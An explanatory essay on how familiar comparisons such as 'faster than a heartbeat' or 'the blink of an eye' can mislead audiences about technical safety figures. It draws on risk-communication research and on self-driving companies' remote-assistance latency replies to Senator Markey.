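# Misleading everyday comparisons in technical claims about AI safety

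## What a familiar comparison does to a technical number

A familiar comparison explains a technical number by setting it beside something the audience already knows. Companies that build AI systems, their critics, and the officials who oversee them often use such comparisons because few people have a feel for a delay in milliseconds or a failure rate per million miles. Suppose a company sells software that watches an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) and alerts a human supervisor when the agent is about to do something harmful. The company advertises that its warning arrives "faster than a heartbeat". Such a claim has four parts: the quantity measured, the statistic reported, the comparator, and the conclusion the audience is meant to draw. The advertisement states only the comparator, the heartbeat.

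The company may have measured only latency, the delay between its software sending the warning and the warning reaching the supervisor's screen. That would leave out the time the software took to recognize the danger and the time the supervisor needs to look up, read and act. The figure might be the delay of a typical warning, the average of all of them, or the slowest on record. A heartbeat is also an imprecise unit, since an adult heart at rest beats about once every 0.6 to 1 second, and faster when the person is frightened. The company presumably wants buyers to conclude that the supervisor will be able to stop the agent in time, though it never says so.

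A real comparison, about energy rather than safety, has the same parts. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, which it equated with watching television for less than nine seconds. Google stated the quantity (energy per text prompt), the statistic (the median) and the comparator (a television, whose power draw works out to roughly 100 watts from these figures), but readers supply the conclusion. They can reasonably conclude that a typical text prompt uses little electricity, but not that Gemini as a whole does, because the total depends on how many prompts people send and how much the heaviest ones consume.

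### The numbers underneath

Suppose the warning company timed nine warnings and recorded these delays, in seconds: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 5.0. The median, or middle value, is 0.5. The average is 1.0, and the worst case is 5.0. So the heartbeat claim is true of the median, doubtful for the average, and false for the slowest warning, which took at least five heartbeats.

A median suits someone who wants to know how long an ordinary warning takes, but a supervisor who relies on warnings to prevent damage needs to know about the slow ones, especially if they come when the system is busiest. Nine timings are also very few for this purpose, since a tenth could be slower still. Nor can a median be used to calculate a total. Multiplying 0.5 seconds by nine gives 4.5 seconds, half the true sum. For the same reason, multiplying Google's median by the number of prompts doesn't give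 Gemini's total consumption.

A rate needs a denominator, the thing it is counted over. If 1,000 people hold 20,000 conversations with a chatbot in a week, and it gives 10 of them one dangerous answer each, the rate is 1 in 100 users, or 1 in 2,000 conversations. A critic will tend to quote the rate per user, and the developer the rate per conversation, and both are correct. The rate per user is twenty times higher because each user had twenty conversations on average.

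Much of what developers report about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which the systems are scored. If a benchmark contains 100 harmful actions and the warning software catches 90, it scores 90 percent. Another 100 actions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. Statisticians express that uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For 90 out of 100, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. For a rival product that catches 87, it runs from about 79 to 92 percent, so the test gives little reason to call the first product better. With 900 caught out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to about 88 to 92 percent. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in which actions were sampled, so adding more tasks does not help if the benchmark looks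 nothing like what agents do in the buyer's office.

### True words and false beliefs

A misleading comparison is literally true but likely to give its audience a false belief that matters to their decision. This makes it harder to catch than a false comparison. If the company's median delay were two seconds, for example, "faster than a heartbeat" would be plainly false, even for an ordinary warning.

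*A new definition*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, uses interest rates to show the difference between a misleading claim and a false one. Suppose rates fell from March to April but are still higher than at the start of the year. Saying that rates fell from March to April would be correct. Saying "interest rates are falling" based on that one month could mislead, and saying that rates are at an all-time low would be false.

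The regulator used to define misleading uses of statistics by what audiences were likely to believe, but it now asks whether the wider evidence supports the statement. The change followed criticism from Kyle Adams, a philosophy doctoral student, who pointed out that two audiences can accept the same fact and draw opposite conclusions about what to do, and that statistics cannot settle which of them is right. This is a fair objection to counting value judgments as false beliefs, but it doesn't apply to factual beliefs. A definition that covers comparisons can hardly leave out the audience, because people only compare a technical number to something familiar, such as a heartbeat, to affect what an audience thinks. The regulator itself still asks what a reasonable person would understand by a claim.

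*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), gives the classic account of how true words can produce a false belief. Grice argued that people in conversation generally assume the other party is cooperating by telling the truth, giving as much information as the exchange requires, and keeping to what is relevant. They use that assumption to infer things the speaker has not said, which Grice called implicatures. In one of his examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks so. If the passer-by knows that the garage is shut, the answer is still true, but the driver's inference is false.

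Buyers of the warning software can reason in the same way. The company chose to mention a heartbeat, which would be odd unless beating one were quick enough for the job. Since the company can see that buyers will think this and hasn't corrected them, they can conclude that it believes the warning comes in time. Buyers may also assume that the company has told them what they need to know, and so suppose that there was no five-second warning to report.

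Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, as in "A typical warning takes half a second, and the slowest in our test took five." Rephrasing the claim generally does not cancel the implicature. "In less time than your heart takes to beat" leaves buyers with the same impression as "half a second" alone, because they are reasoning from what the company chose to tell them, whatever words it used.

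Experimental evidence suggests that readers take a comparator as a standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a short report on a study that had found no gap between girls and boys in mathematics. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, and others read the logically equivalent statement that boys do just as well as girls. The researchers then asked which group was naturally more skilled. Among readers who did not later name the comparison as an influence on their answer, 77 percent chose boys when boys were the comparator, against 35 percent when girls were. Among readers who did name it, the difference was smaller, at 51 percent against 29 percent. A similar effect appeared with children from Montana and Wyoming, a pair chosen because people had no strong prior view of which was better.

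The readers most skilled at inferring a speaker's beliefs from wording were also the most likely to favor the group used as the standard, so carelessness is a poor explanation. These experiments compared groups of people, and their percentages may not apply to a claim that software is "as accurate as a radiologist", but the mechanism plausibly does. A reader takes the radiologist as the standard and may never ask which radiologist it was, what they were reading, or how much time they had.

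An honest speaker can make a misleading comparison. The marketing department may have copied the median from an engineer's slide without knowing about the slow warnings. Philosophers call the deliberate use of a true statement to imply a falsehood "paltering". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) distinguishes it from lying, which on the traditional definition requires a statement the speaker believes to be false. Many of the philosophers surveyed in the entry use "deceive" only for intentional acts, but use "mislead" for accidental ones too.

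The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation considered judging whether people intended to mislead, but decided against it. *Misleadingness* (2021) explains that judging intention is difficult, subjective and likely to cause needless controversy. A court might need to establish intention, but a buyer who wrongly believes that every warning arrives within half a second is in the same position whether or not the company planned it.

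### Size, importance and acceptability

A speaker can use a comparison to show how large a number is, to show how much it matters, or to argue that people should accept it, and it is easy to move from one use to another without noticing. Comparing a warning's half-second delay to a heartbeat gives a fair idea of how long the delay is. Whether it matters depends on what the AI agent can do in that time. An agent that drafts letters can do little harm, while one with access to a company's customer database might delete it. Whether a buyer should accept the delay also depends partly on the alternatives. If the agent could wait for approval before any risky step, for example, the speed of the warning would hardly matter.

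*Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by an expert committee of the National Academies, says that comparing risks can help people grasp unfamiliar magnitudes but cannot by itself establish what level of risk is acceptable. It also cautions that comparisons can mislead people about magnitudes. One of its examples is a published statement about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The statement said that for anyone living for 20 years with radon above a certain concentration, the risk can equal or exceed the 2 percent risk of death in a car accident. According to the report, this might help people understand the size of the radon risk but might also mislead them, because it did not specify the levels of exposure being compared and left out harms short of death.

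A small experiment shows size and acceptability coming apart. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, had 117 people act as jurors in an invented case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All of them learned that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 per million. Thirty jurors heard no comparison at first. They rated the risk at 3.53 on a seven-point scale, and 54 percent found the company guilty of exposing students and staff to unreasonable risk. The researchers then showed them a table of larger risks, among them 11 deaths per million from eating peanut butter every day and 88,000 from smoking a pack a day for 20 years. Twenty-one of the thirty lowered their rating of the risk. Only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. (People who have just given a verdict may be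 reluctant to take it back, which could account for some of this.)

Other jurors saw the table before they answered, together with testimony from a defense expert who would have had no concern about sending family members to the school. Only 30 percent of them said guilty, but the expert had argued outright that the risk was acceptable, so the result cannot be attributed to the table alone. The remaining jurors also heard a witness for the school, who objected that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, that the children had not chosen to be exposed, and that the average asbestos level might not represent higher peaks during repair work. Of these jurors, 52 percent said guilty, almost exactly the same share as among jurors who saw no comparison.

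Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988), in *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, had already warned managers of chemical plants about the crudest version of the argument, in which a manager tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive there. The manager seems to be claiming that the smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive have given up their right to object. Neither claim follows, because driving is voluntary, familiar and largely under the driver's control, and breathing the plant's emissions is none of these. The manual mostly covers what audiences will resent rather than what misleads them. A comparison that people like but that leaves them with a false belief is worse than a fair one that annoys them.

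Alarming comparisons have to pass the same test. A critic of the warning software could cite the five-second delay and say that a supervisor has time to sip some coffee before hearing of the danger. Only one warning in nine takes that long. An audience that thinks this delay is typical has been misled as badly as the buyer who thinks every warning arrives in less than a heartbeat.

### Who makes these claims and who relies on them

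The National Academies committee noted that people with the strongest interest in a decision are often the most eager to talk about its risks, and that their interests differ. Its example was a 1984 dispute over food contaminated with the chemical ethylene dibromide. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called it a long-term problem that existing guidelines handled adequately. At about the same time, health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were taking contaminated grain products off the shelves, food-industry experts were playing down the risk, and scientists from environmental groups were attacking the government for doing nothing. In AI, developers have products to sell, critics have campaigns to win, and officials have policies to defend.

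Some people who rely on the comparisons can check them more easily than others. A large buyer can ask the warning company for its nine timings, and a regulator may have the power to demand them. Legislators often get the comparison from a briefing, and most of the public gets it from the news, by which time it may have changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a set of such comparisons in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* lists governments, industry and the public as the intended audience. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models had begun to complete expert-level cybersecurity tasks "typically requiring 10+ years of experience". The UK government's public announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, turned this minimum into a maximum by describing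 an expert-level task "requiring up to 10 years of experience".

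## Deciding whether a comparison will help the audience

There is good evidence that comparisons can help people understand numbers. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) ran three randomized online experiments with more than 3,200 people. They took measurements from news articles and gave some readers an extra clause that put the number in more familiar terms, using a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. One article reported that Americans own almost 300 million firearms. According to Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the study, the extra clause was that this is about one firearm for every person in the United States.

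The clauses made readers better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they had not read, and noticing when the researchers had altered a figure. In the firearms case, for example, anyone who remembers "about one each" can work out the 300 million from the size of the population, and would be suspicious of an article that said 3 billion. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) puts the gain in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15 percent. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) tested sentences such as "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas" on more than 1,000 people, and still found better comprehension six weeks later.

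All of these tasks concern the size of a number. They don't measure whether readers got better at judging safety, or whether the number mattered to a decision they had to make. Someone who remembers for six weeks that a warning takes less than a heartbeat may still not know whether a supervisor can act on it. If they wrongly inferred that the supervisor can, a memorable comparison may also help that belief last.

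### Which comparators work

Hullman and colleagues built software that compares measurements to familiar objects, and tested two kinds of comparison. One names objects of about the same size, so that 28 pounds becomes roughly the weight of a microwave. The other uses an object as a unit, so that 3 feet becomes twice the height of a single bed. They showed 120 online workers pictures of objects such as a grand piano and a gas range, and asked them to guess a weight, height, length or volume by moving a slider. On some trials the software displayed comparisons for the slider's current value.

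Without comparisons, the guesses were off by 35 percent on average. Comparisons to an object of similar size cut the error by about 8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 12). Comparisons to multiples of an object produced no reliable improvement. The researchers suspect that people found it tiring to interpret a multiple that changed every time they moved the slider. If so, a single multiple in a printed sentence might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of comparisons to football fields and Olympic swimming pools, which usually involve hundreds of them.

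In a separate study, 31 workers rated how well news articles helped them understand the measurements they contained. Comparisons with objects of similar size and comparisons using multiples each raised the ratings by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, with no reliable difference between them. Yet only the objects of similar size had made people's guesses more accurate. The guesses came from different people doing a different task, but the mismatch is still a reason to doubt studies that rely on readers to report their own understanding. *Beyond Numbers* (2024), for instance, evaluated a system that uses generative AI to produce analogies for data by asking 80 people whether the analogies made the data easier to understand. Their answers are better evidence of what people enjoy reading than of what they understand.

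A comparator also needs a reasonably stable size. A car is familiar, but it might cost $15,000 or more than $100,000. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, asked members of the public to suggest familiar things that cost a given amount, and had others rate the suggestions. Seventy-one scored well enough on familiarity and helpfulness. People then looked up the actual costs, and a suggestion was kept only if at least three people had checked it and their median answer was within 20 percent of the intended amount. Only 34 of the 71 met both conditions. Many of the comparators people use for AI systems, such as a doctor, a driver or an expert with ten years' experience, vary at least as much as cars do.

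Even accurate comparisons can leave quite different impressions. Cao and colleagues' software produced three for a $100 million cut to the US military budget: about 30 cents per American, about the price of a high-end private jet, and about 0.01 percent of the military budget. A politician could make the cut sound serious by mentioning the jet, or trivial by mentioning the percentage. The percentage is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether the armed forces will notice the cut, but a taxpayer might reasonably prefer the 30 cents. A database of familiar objects can't determine which comparison the audience needs.

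Sometimes it is best to add no comparison. Cao and colleagues asked 62 people to imagine they were writing news articles and to pick one of three comparisons for each dollar amount, or none. They picked none 35 percent of the time. In a smaller follow-up, about a tenth of the explanations people gave for their choices were that the number was already clear. One person wrote that "$1.5 million is easy to understand." The study measured what writers prefer and did not test whether the chosen comparisons taught readers anything.

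### When a plain number does as well

It is fairer to test a comparison against a well-chosen number. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) did this in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, running four experiments in which nearly 5,000 people made a decision as well as an estimate.

Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther. The winner would receive 250 "Ice Dollars" and the loser nothing. Participants could rent a premium boulder, which would let them beat the opponent's standard one 57 times in 100 instead of 50. The premium boulder was therefore worth 7 percent of 250, or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to anyone who cared only about average winnings.

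In the first experiment, participants learned only about averages. Some read that the premium boulder slid 4 meters farther on average, others that it slid 4 percent farther, and others saw a graph of the two averages with confidence intervals. Every group offered far too much, missing the right price by an average of 41 to 66 Ice Dollars, depending on the description. Those who saw the graph thought they would win about 90 times in 100. Individual slides varied by much more than 4 meters, so the premium boulder often lost, but none of the descriptions made that clear. The confidence intervals showed how precisely the researchers knew each average, but participants seem to have mistaken them for the spread of individual slides.

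Comparing two AI systems by their average scores can mislead people, even those who know the older system well. "Four points better than the previous model" could mean that the new model does better on nearly every task or on slightly more than half of them.

In the second experiment, 1,800 people made an offer after seeing the misleading graph, and most then received one more piece of information before revising their offer. Telling one group that they could expect to win 57 times in 100 cut the error in their offers by 53 percent on average. Another group read that the premium boulder would win about as often as a random 16-year-old American woman is taller than a random 15-year-old. This worked about as well as the number, with no statistically significant difference. A third group read that the boulder would win about as often as the high temperature in New York City is higher on February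 15 than on January 15. That is also true 57 percent of the time, but the comparison helped significantly less.

The likely reason is that people know more about teenagers' heights than about New York's weather. When the researchers asked how often the older woman would be taller, the answers clustered fairly closely around 57 in 100. The answers about the weather were further off on average and more scattered. Such a comparison depends entirely on what the audience already believes about the comparator, which a writer can find out by asking them.

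The third experiment gave another 1,200 people the plain number, "57 times in 100", together with a second piece of information, which for some was one of the comparisons. None of the additions, including the comparison with teenagers, significantly improved on the number alone, and none did any harm. However, the contest was imaginary, the researchers tested only one size of advantage, and even the better-informed participants offered well over 17.5. Even so, this experiment is the closest of these studies to the choice a buyer or regulator faces.

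*Communicating large amounts*, an article for journalists, reports a less formal experiment whose results were less favorable to comparisons. Players of an online game had to pick the right order of magnitude for a quantity, such as a government's budget. The game showed the possible answers as numerals, in words ("1 million"), or as comparisons ("the lifetime earning of an average employee"). People in 66 countries played about 2,000 times and answered more than 32,000 questions. They did significantly worse with comparisons than with numbers in either form, and the article concludes that journalists should stop using comparisons such as football fields.

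The players chose to take part, and a guessing game is not much like reading the news. The game also replaced the number with the comparison, whereas readers of the firearms article in the experiments by Barrio and colleagues had both. That difference probably explains much of the conflict between the results, so one easy precaution is to keep the original number next to the comparison.

Some questions in the game were exceptions to the average result. Players chose the right answer for the French central government's budget only four times in ten when the options were numbers, but four times in five when the right answer read "twice the budget of Spain". Few of them can have known what Spain spends, but they knew that France and Spain are broadly similar countries, with budgets that ought to be similar too. They did slightly worse than chance when asked to compare the budget of the European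 institutions with Sweden's, presumably because they had no idea what would be normal. The article infers that a comparison helps when it shows people whether an amount is ordinary for its kind.

For AI, this would favor comparing a system's failure rate with the previous version's or a rival product's rather than with something from daily life. But the French example also shows a weakness, because players reached the right answer by assuming nothing surprising was going on. If France had spent twenty times as much as Spain, that assumption would have misled them, and surprising cases are often the ones people most need to hear about.

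### Comparing one risk with another

Comparing risks involves more than their size, because people also care about who imposes a risk, who benefits from it and whether they can avoid it. The best-known guide to choosing such comparisons is the manual that Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote for managers of chemical plants. Its chapter on risk comparisons sorts them into five ranks, starting with those that least strain a community's trust in the plant.

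| Rank | What the speaker compares | Example from the manual, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| First | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or as different people estimate it | The risk is 40 percent lower than before we installed the scrubbers |
| Second | Acting and not acting, alternative solutions, or the same risk in different places | Burning our waste carries this risk, and burying it carries that one |
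| Third | Average and peak risk, or one source of a harm and all its sources | Our emissions would raise the town's lung cancer cases from 500 to 500.15 a year |
| Fourth | Risk and cost, risk and benefit, or one cause of a disease and another | Our emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon does |
| Fifth | Unrelated risks | Our emissions are less dangerous than your drive to this meeting |

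A company selling software to monitor AI agents could make comparisons of every rank. Saying that this year's version misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions, down from 17 last year, would belong in the first rank. Saying that a customer is more likely to lose files by spilling coffee on a laptop than through a missed warning would belong in the fifth.

A comparison in the top rank can still mislead. The "40 percent lower" example leaves out the starting risk, which might have been enormous. A comparison with a standard is useful only if the standard is sound. In a note on the second rank, the manual usefully warns speakers who compare solutions not to leave out any that carry less risk than the one they favor. For example, someone comparing burning waste with burying it could easily forget to mention producing less of it.

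The manual's ranking is based on experience, and the first test did not support it. *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Roth, Morgan and colleagues, 1990) reports a study in which four diverse groups of people judged the acceptability of 14 statements the manual uses to illustrate its categories. Their judgments did not correlate with the ones the manual predicted.

Slovic and Covello, who helped write the manual, wrote a response with Nancy Kraus. They were particularly surprised that people had rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well, since critics had attacked such comparisons for years. When Lord Rothschild recommended them on British television in 1978, an editorial in *Nature* called them "the kindergarten of risk". Slovic, Covello and Kraus conceded that the critics may have been wrong, and that comparing unrelated risks could be useful if the speaker frames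 it carefully.

Slovic and colleagues urged caution about the test by Roth and colleagues, which used a single scenario in which people advised a plant manager who was about to address a concerned community in a calm setting. Slovic and colleagues expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience. They also noted that the unrelated comparison in the test came with an explicit disclaimer that its only purpose was to put the size of the risk in context. Many real comparisons have no such disclaimer, and speakers often use them to argue that a risk is acceptable. Both points are plausible, but people can usually find reasons why a test of their own theory was unfair, and neither point is enough to justify using the ranking as a general guide.

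In a note to the online edition of the whole manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* by Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), Sandman also acknowledged that later research had not supported all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions". Sandman stood by the advice on the worst comparisons. In Sandman's view, they fail because they set a risk that outrages people beside one that doesn't, and this matters most when the audience is already outraged. Roth and colleagues used a calm scenario, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

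### Why a smaller risk may still be unacceptable

A fifth-rank comparison such as "This is less risky than driving, so you should accept it" is a bad argument even when the audience likes it. People accept the risk of driving because they benefit from it and have no safer way to make many journeys. A smaller risk may be less acceptable if it brings them no benefit or if someone could remove it cheaply. The argument would also let a company impose any number of new risks on people, one at a time, as long as each was smaller than a risk they already accept.

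The manual lists six things people consider besides the size of a risk: whether it could produce a catastrophe, how much they dread it, whether they chose it, how new it is, how familiar it is, and whether they can control it. Driving to a meeting differs from a plant's emissions on most of these. Peanut butter, which can contain a natural poison called aflatoxin, may be an even worse comparison. People know that driving is dangerous, but few think of peanut butter as a hazard, so a manager who mentions it is likely to sound patronizing and hard to believe.

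Slovic and colleagues ran a mock asbestos trial in which some jurors saw a table of larger risks, including peanut butter, along with an expert's reassurance. Guilty verdicts were rarer among these jurors than among those who saw no comparison, but not among jurors who also heard a critic reply. Jurors' ratings of the risk followed the same pattern, averaging 3.53 on a seven-point scale with no comparison, 2.48 with the table and reassurance, and 3.53 again when the critic was added.

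The last figure is odd, because the critic had conceded that the risk might be very low. The critic testified mostly about whether the risk was acceptable, but also questioned the accuracy of the estimate, so perhaps jurors stopped believing the number. Or perhaps people who are asked how high a risk is don't separate its size from its unfairness as neatly as statisticians do. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

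The study was also small, with groups of 30, 27 and 60 members. The 30 percent who said guilty after the table and the reassurance were eight of 27 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 48 percent. The jurors had answered an advertisement in a community newspaper and read brief statements from invented witnesses. Slovic and colleagues call the study modest and say that the few earlier experiments on risk messages were also closer to demonstrations. The study does demonstrate that a reassuring comparison can lose its effect as soon as somebody answers it. Any large AI developer should expect critics, so it can't count on a favorable comparison to do much to reassure its audience.

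### One drop in 500 barrels

Chemical companies especially liked to describe tiny concentrations by comparing them to familiar things. One part per billion, for instance, is a drop of vermouth in 500 barrels of gin, or one second in 32 years. The manual has two tables of these comparisons in an appendix. According to Sandman, the client, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, wanted the tables most, and the authors wrote the rest of the manual to soften them. Under each table they warned that using it to compare risks could damage the speaker's credibility.

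Covello and colleagues gave four reasons for the warning. The comparisons emphasize how small the quantity is, which tends to make the risk seem small. Audiences distrust them when they come from someone with an obvious interest in playing down the risk. They mean little unless the speaker also says how toxic the chemical is. They can also backfire, because a memorable image like a drop of vermouth in a sea of gin can give listeners who had never thought about parts per billion a vivid picture of the poison in the water.

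The third reason is the most important for avoiding misleading people. Suppose one chemical harms people at concentrations above 1,000 parts per billion, and another at concentrations above 0.1. At one part per billion, the first is harmless and the second is at ten times its limit, yet "one drop in 500 barrels" describes both. The comparison is accurate in each case, but it doesn't help the audience decide whether to drink the water.

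The same problem arises with rare failures of AI systems. The manual's tables liken one part in a million to a single pancake in a stack four miles high. A developer could use this image for a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer per million conversations. It makes the failures seem negligible, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would give 100 dangerous answers daily. The image also leaves out what the answers contained, which might be poor advice about a rash or usable instructions for making a weapon. An audience needs this information, the equivalent of potency, to make sense of the rate.

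These images are also hard to check, so mistakes survive. One of the tables, adapted from data supplied by the public-relations firm Hill and Knowlton, illustrates one part per billion with a single sheet in a roll of toilet paper stretching from New York to London. A sheet is about 4.5 inches long and the cities are about 3,460 miles apart, so the roll would contain about 49 million sheets, and the comparison is wrong by a factor of about twenty. Hardly anyone would notice, because nobody has a feel for the number of sheets between New York and London, and for the same reason the comparison doesn't make one part per billion easier to grasp.

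### Choosing between a comparison and the number

A comparison is most likely to help when the audience has no feel for the unit and the quantity is compared to something of about the same size that they know accurately. "About the size of Texas" meets these conditions for an American reading an area in square kilometers, but it may not help a reader in Kenya. For an audience that knows the unit, the comparison may add only the writer's opinion of whether the number is large.

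Doing some arithmetic for readers is often better than giving them a comparison. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review of research on presenting numbers to the public, reports that people often prefer to be given numbers, and that doing so can increase comprehension and trust and reduce overestimates of risk. The review adds that numbers are of little use to people who can't work with them, and recommends doing the calculations for the audience.

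Changing the unit can make a difference obvious without an everyday comparison. Cao and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Larrick and Soll, who found that people made better decisions when they saw fuel economy in gallons per 100 miles instead of miles per gallon. Going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons every 100 miles, and going from 25 to 50 saves only 2, although the second looks like the bigger improvement. Rounding helps too. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022) tested rounding on numbers in news stories, and according to Cao and colleagues' summary, it greatly improved people's ability to remember the figures and make estimates from them. Error rates can similarly be made clearer by stating them as counts of people or events.

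Comparisons of risks call for more restraint, since the audience may take any of them as an argument for accepting the risk. Saying "this is only to give a sense of the size" may help. The statement that did surprisingly well with Roth and colleagues' participants included a similar disclaimer, though the study didn't compare versions with and without it. When the audience has a real choice to make, comparing its options is usually more informative than comparing any of them with an everyday risk such as eating peanut butter. A buyer deciding whether to let an AI agent work unsupervised would learn more from the rates of damage with and without an approval step than from comparisons with household accidents.

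Whatever a writer decides, someone outside the project should read the draft before it is published. Covello, Sandman and Slovic knew as much about risk communication as anyone in 1988, yet they could not predict which of their sentences people would find acceptable. In their response with Kraus, Slovic and Covello concluded that messages should be tested. The National Academies committee similarly recommended in 1989 that organizations show draft messages to outsiders to see whether they notice distortions the writers missed.

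It is more useful to ask readers what they believe after reading a comparison than to ask them to spot distortions. They will miss some distortions, because people who have been misled generally don't know it. Asking whether they found the comparison helpful isn't enough either, given how much Hullman and colleagues' readers liked the multiples. The company could ask readers of its claim that a warning arrives "faster than a heartbeat" to estimate how long the slowest warning takes, and to say whether a supervisor would have time to stop the agent. If most answer "about a second" and "yes", the company needs to rewrite the claim.

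## Comparing delays with a blink of an eye

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, but when one encounters something it can't interpret, such as traffic cones scattered across two lanes, it can request advice from a person in a distant office. This is called remote assistance, and the car stays in control of its own driving throughout. It differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers the car and sets its speed.

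On February 3, 2026, the office of Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles in the United States (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Among other questions, it asked for the average and worst-case latency from the car's request until a human begins to deal with it, and from the human's input until the car carries it out. Read literally, this leaves out the time the human spends looking at the scene and deciding, which may be the longest part of the delay.

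Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explained that Aurora's specialists only advise, and that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Markey's office published this letter with the other six replies.

Waymo gave figures for a narrower quantity, latency, which its reply defined as the time needed to transmit a piece of information between the car and the assistant. The median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Waymo added "for context" that a blink typically lasts between 100 and 400 milliseconds. Elsewhere in the letter, it wrote that the average time from a request to the delivery of advice, including the time the human takes, is "a matter of seconds".

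On the same day, Waymo published a version for the public, *Advice, not control* (2026), which describes the connection as being "as fast as the blink of an eye" and repeats the two medians. It omits the figures in seconds, although a reader could find them by following a link to the letter.

### What the blink leaves out

Waymo didn't say how long "a matter of seconds" is, so this example assumes five seconds. If messages travel equally fast in both directions, a request to a US center and its answer spend about 0.3 seconds in transit, or 6 percent of the exchange. Most of the rest is presumably a person reading a screen. For the Philippines, the round trip takes about half a second, longer than the slowest blink in Waymo's range.

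Markey had asked for the worst case, but Waymo gave only a median, which doesn't show how slow the slowest messages are. Waymo explained that assistants must escalate the problem when latency becomes significant, and that a car unable to keep a stable connection is designed to find a safe place to pull over, but it didn't say how often this happens.

A blink is also a very imprecise unit. Waymo's range for a blink is 100 to 400 milliseconds, so delays of 150 and 250 milliseconds both count as "a blink" even though the second is two-thirds longer. Waymo's latency could quadruple within that range and the comparison would still hold. Waymo does print the medians alongside the comparison, so a careful reader can use those instead.

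A blink is a fair guide to the length of the delay. But drivers blink many times a minute without harm, so the comparison also suggests that the delay is harmless. That may well be true, but only because of how the car behaves while it waits.

### What the other companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey's office sent follow-up questions and published the results at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines these results with the companies' original replies.

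| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to human, 80 ms back | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None reported | None reported |
| Tesla | None reported | None reported |

Markey was right to ask for both typical and worst-case latency, because May Mobility's typical latency is among the lowest in the table but its worst case is roughly four times as long.

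It is hard to see how the range of average delays, from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, "exposes serious risks", as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says. Motional looks slowest because its cars' messages take 300 milliseconds to reach a human. The replies take only 80, probably because the cars send video and the humans send short instructions, so the round trip takes 380 milliseconds. If the other companies' messages take equally long in both directions, the round trip takes 400 milliseconds at Nuro and 500 for Waymo's centers in the Philippines. The companies may also have measured different things, since some could have included the time needed to compress and display the video and others not. May Mobility declined to reveal how often its assistants step in, partly because such unstandardized figures "could be misleading", but it did give its latency, which is open to the same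 objection.

Tesla gave no latency figure, which matters more than the spread among the other companies' figures. It was the only one of the seven to report that it lets remote operators drive its cars. They may do so only as a last resort, taking over at 2 mph or less and driving no faster than 10 mph, but latency still directly affects safety when a human is steering.

In its conclusion, Markey's office criticized the industry's "significant variation" in "response times", and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* repeated the criticism. But the companies had mostly reported transmission delays. Only Waymo's "matter of seconds" described how long a human takes to respond. Markey's office had treated transmission delays as response times, as the blink comparison did, but this time to alarm people.

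### How far the car travels

Multiplying a delay by the car's speed makes it more meaningful by turning it into a distance. A car covers about 29 meters a second at 65 mph and about 11 at 25 mph.

| Delay | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms (Waymo's US median) | 1.7 m | 4.4 m |
| 250 ms (Waymo's overseas median) | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
| 5 s (an assumed full exchange) | 56 m | 145 m |

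For remote driving, the distance the car travels during the delay is a better comparison than a blink. If a car is going 65 mph and the remote driver's video is 250 milliseconds old, the driver sees the road from 7.3 meters behind the car's current position. Any steering correction then takes more time to reach the car.

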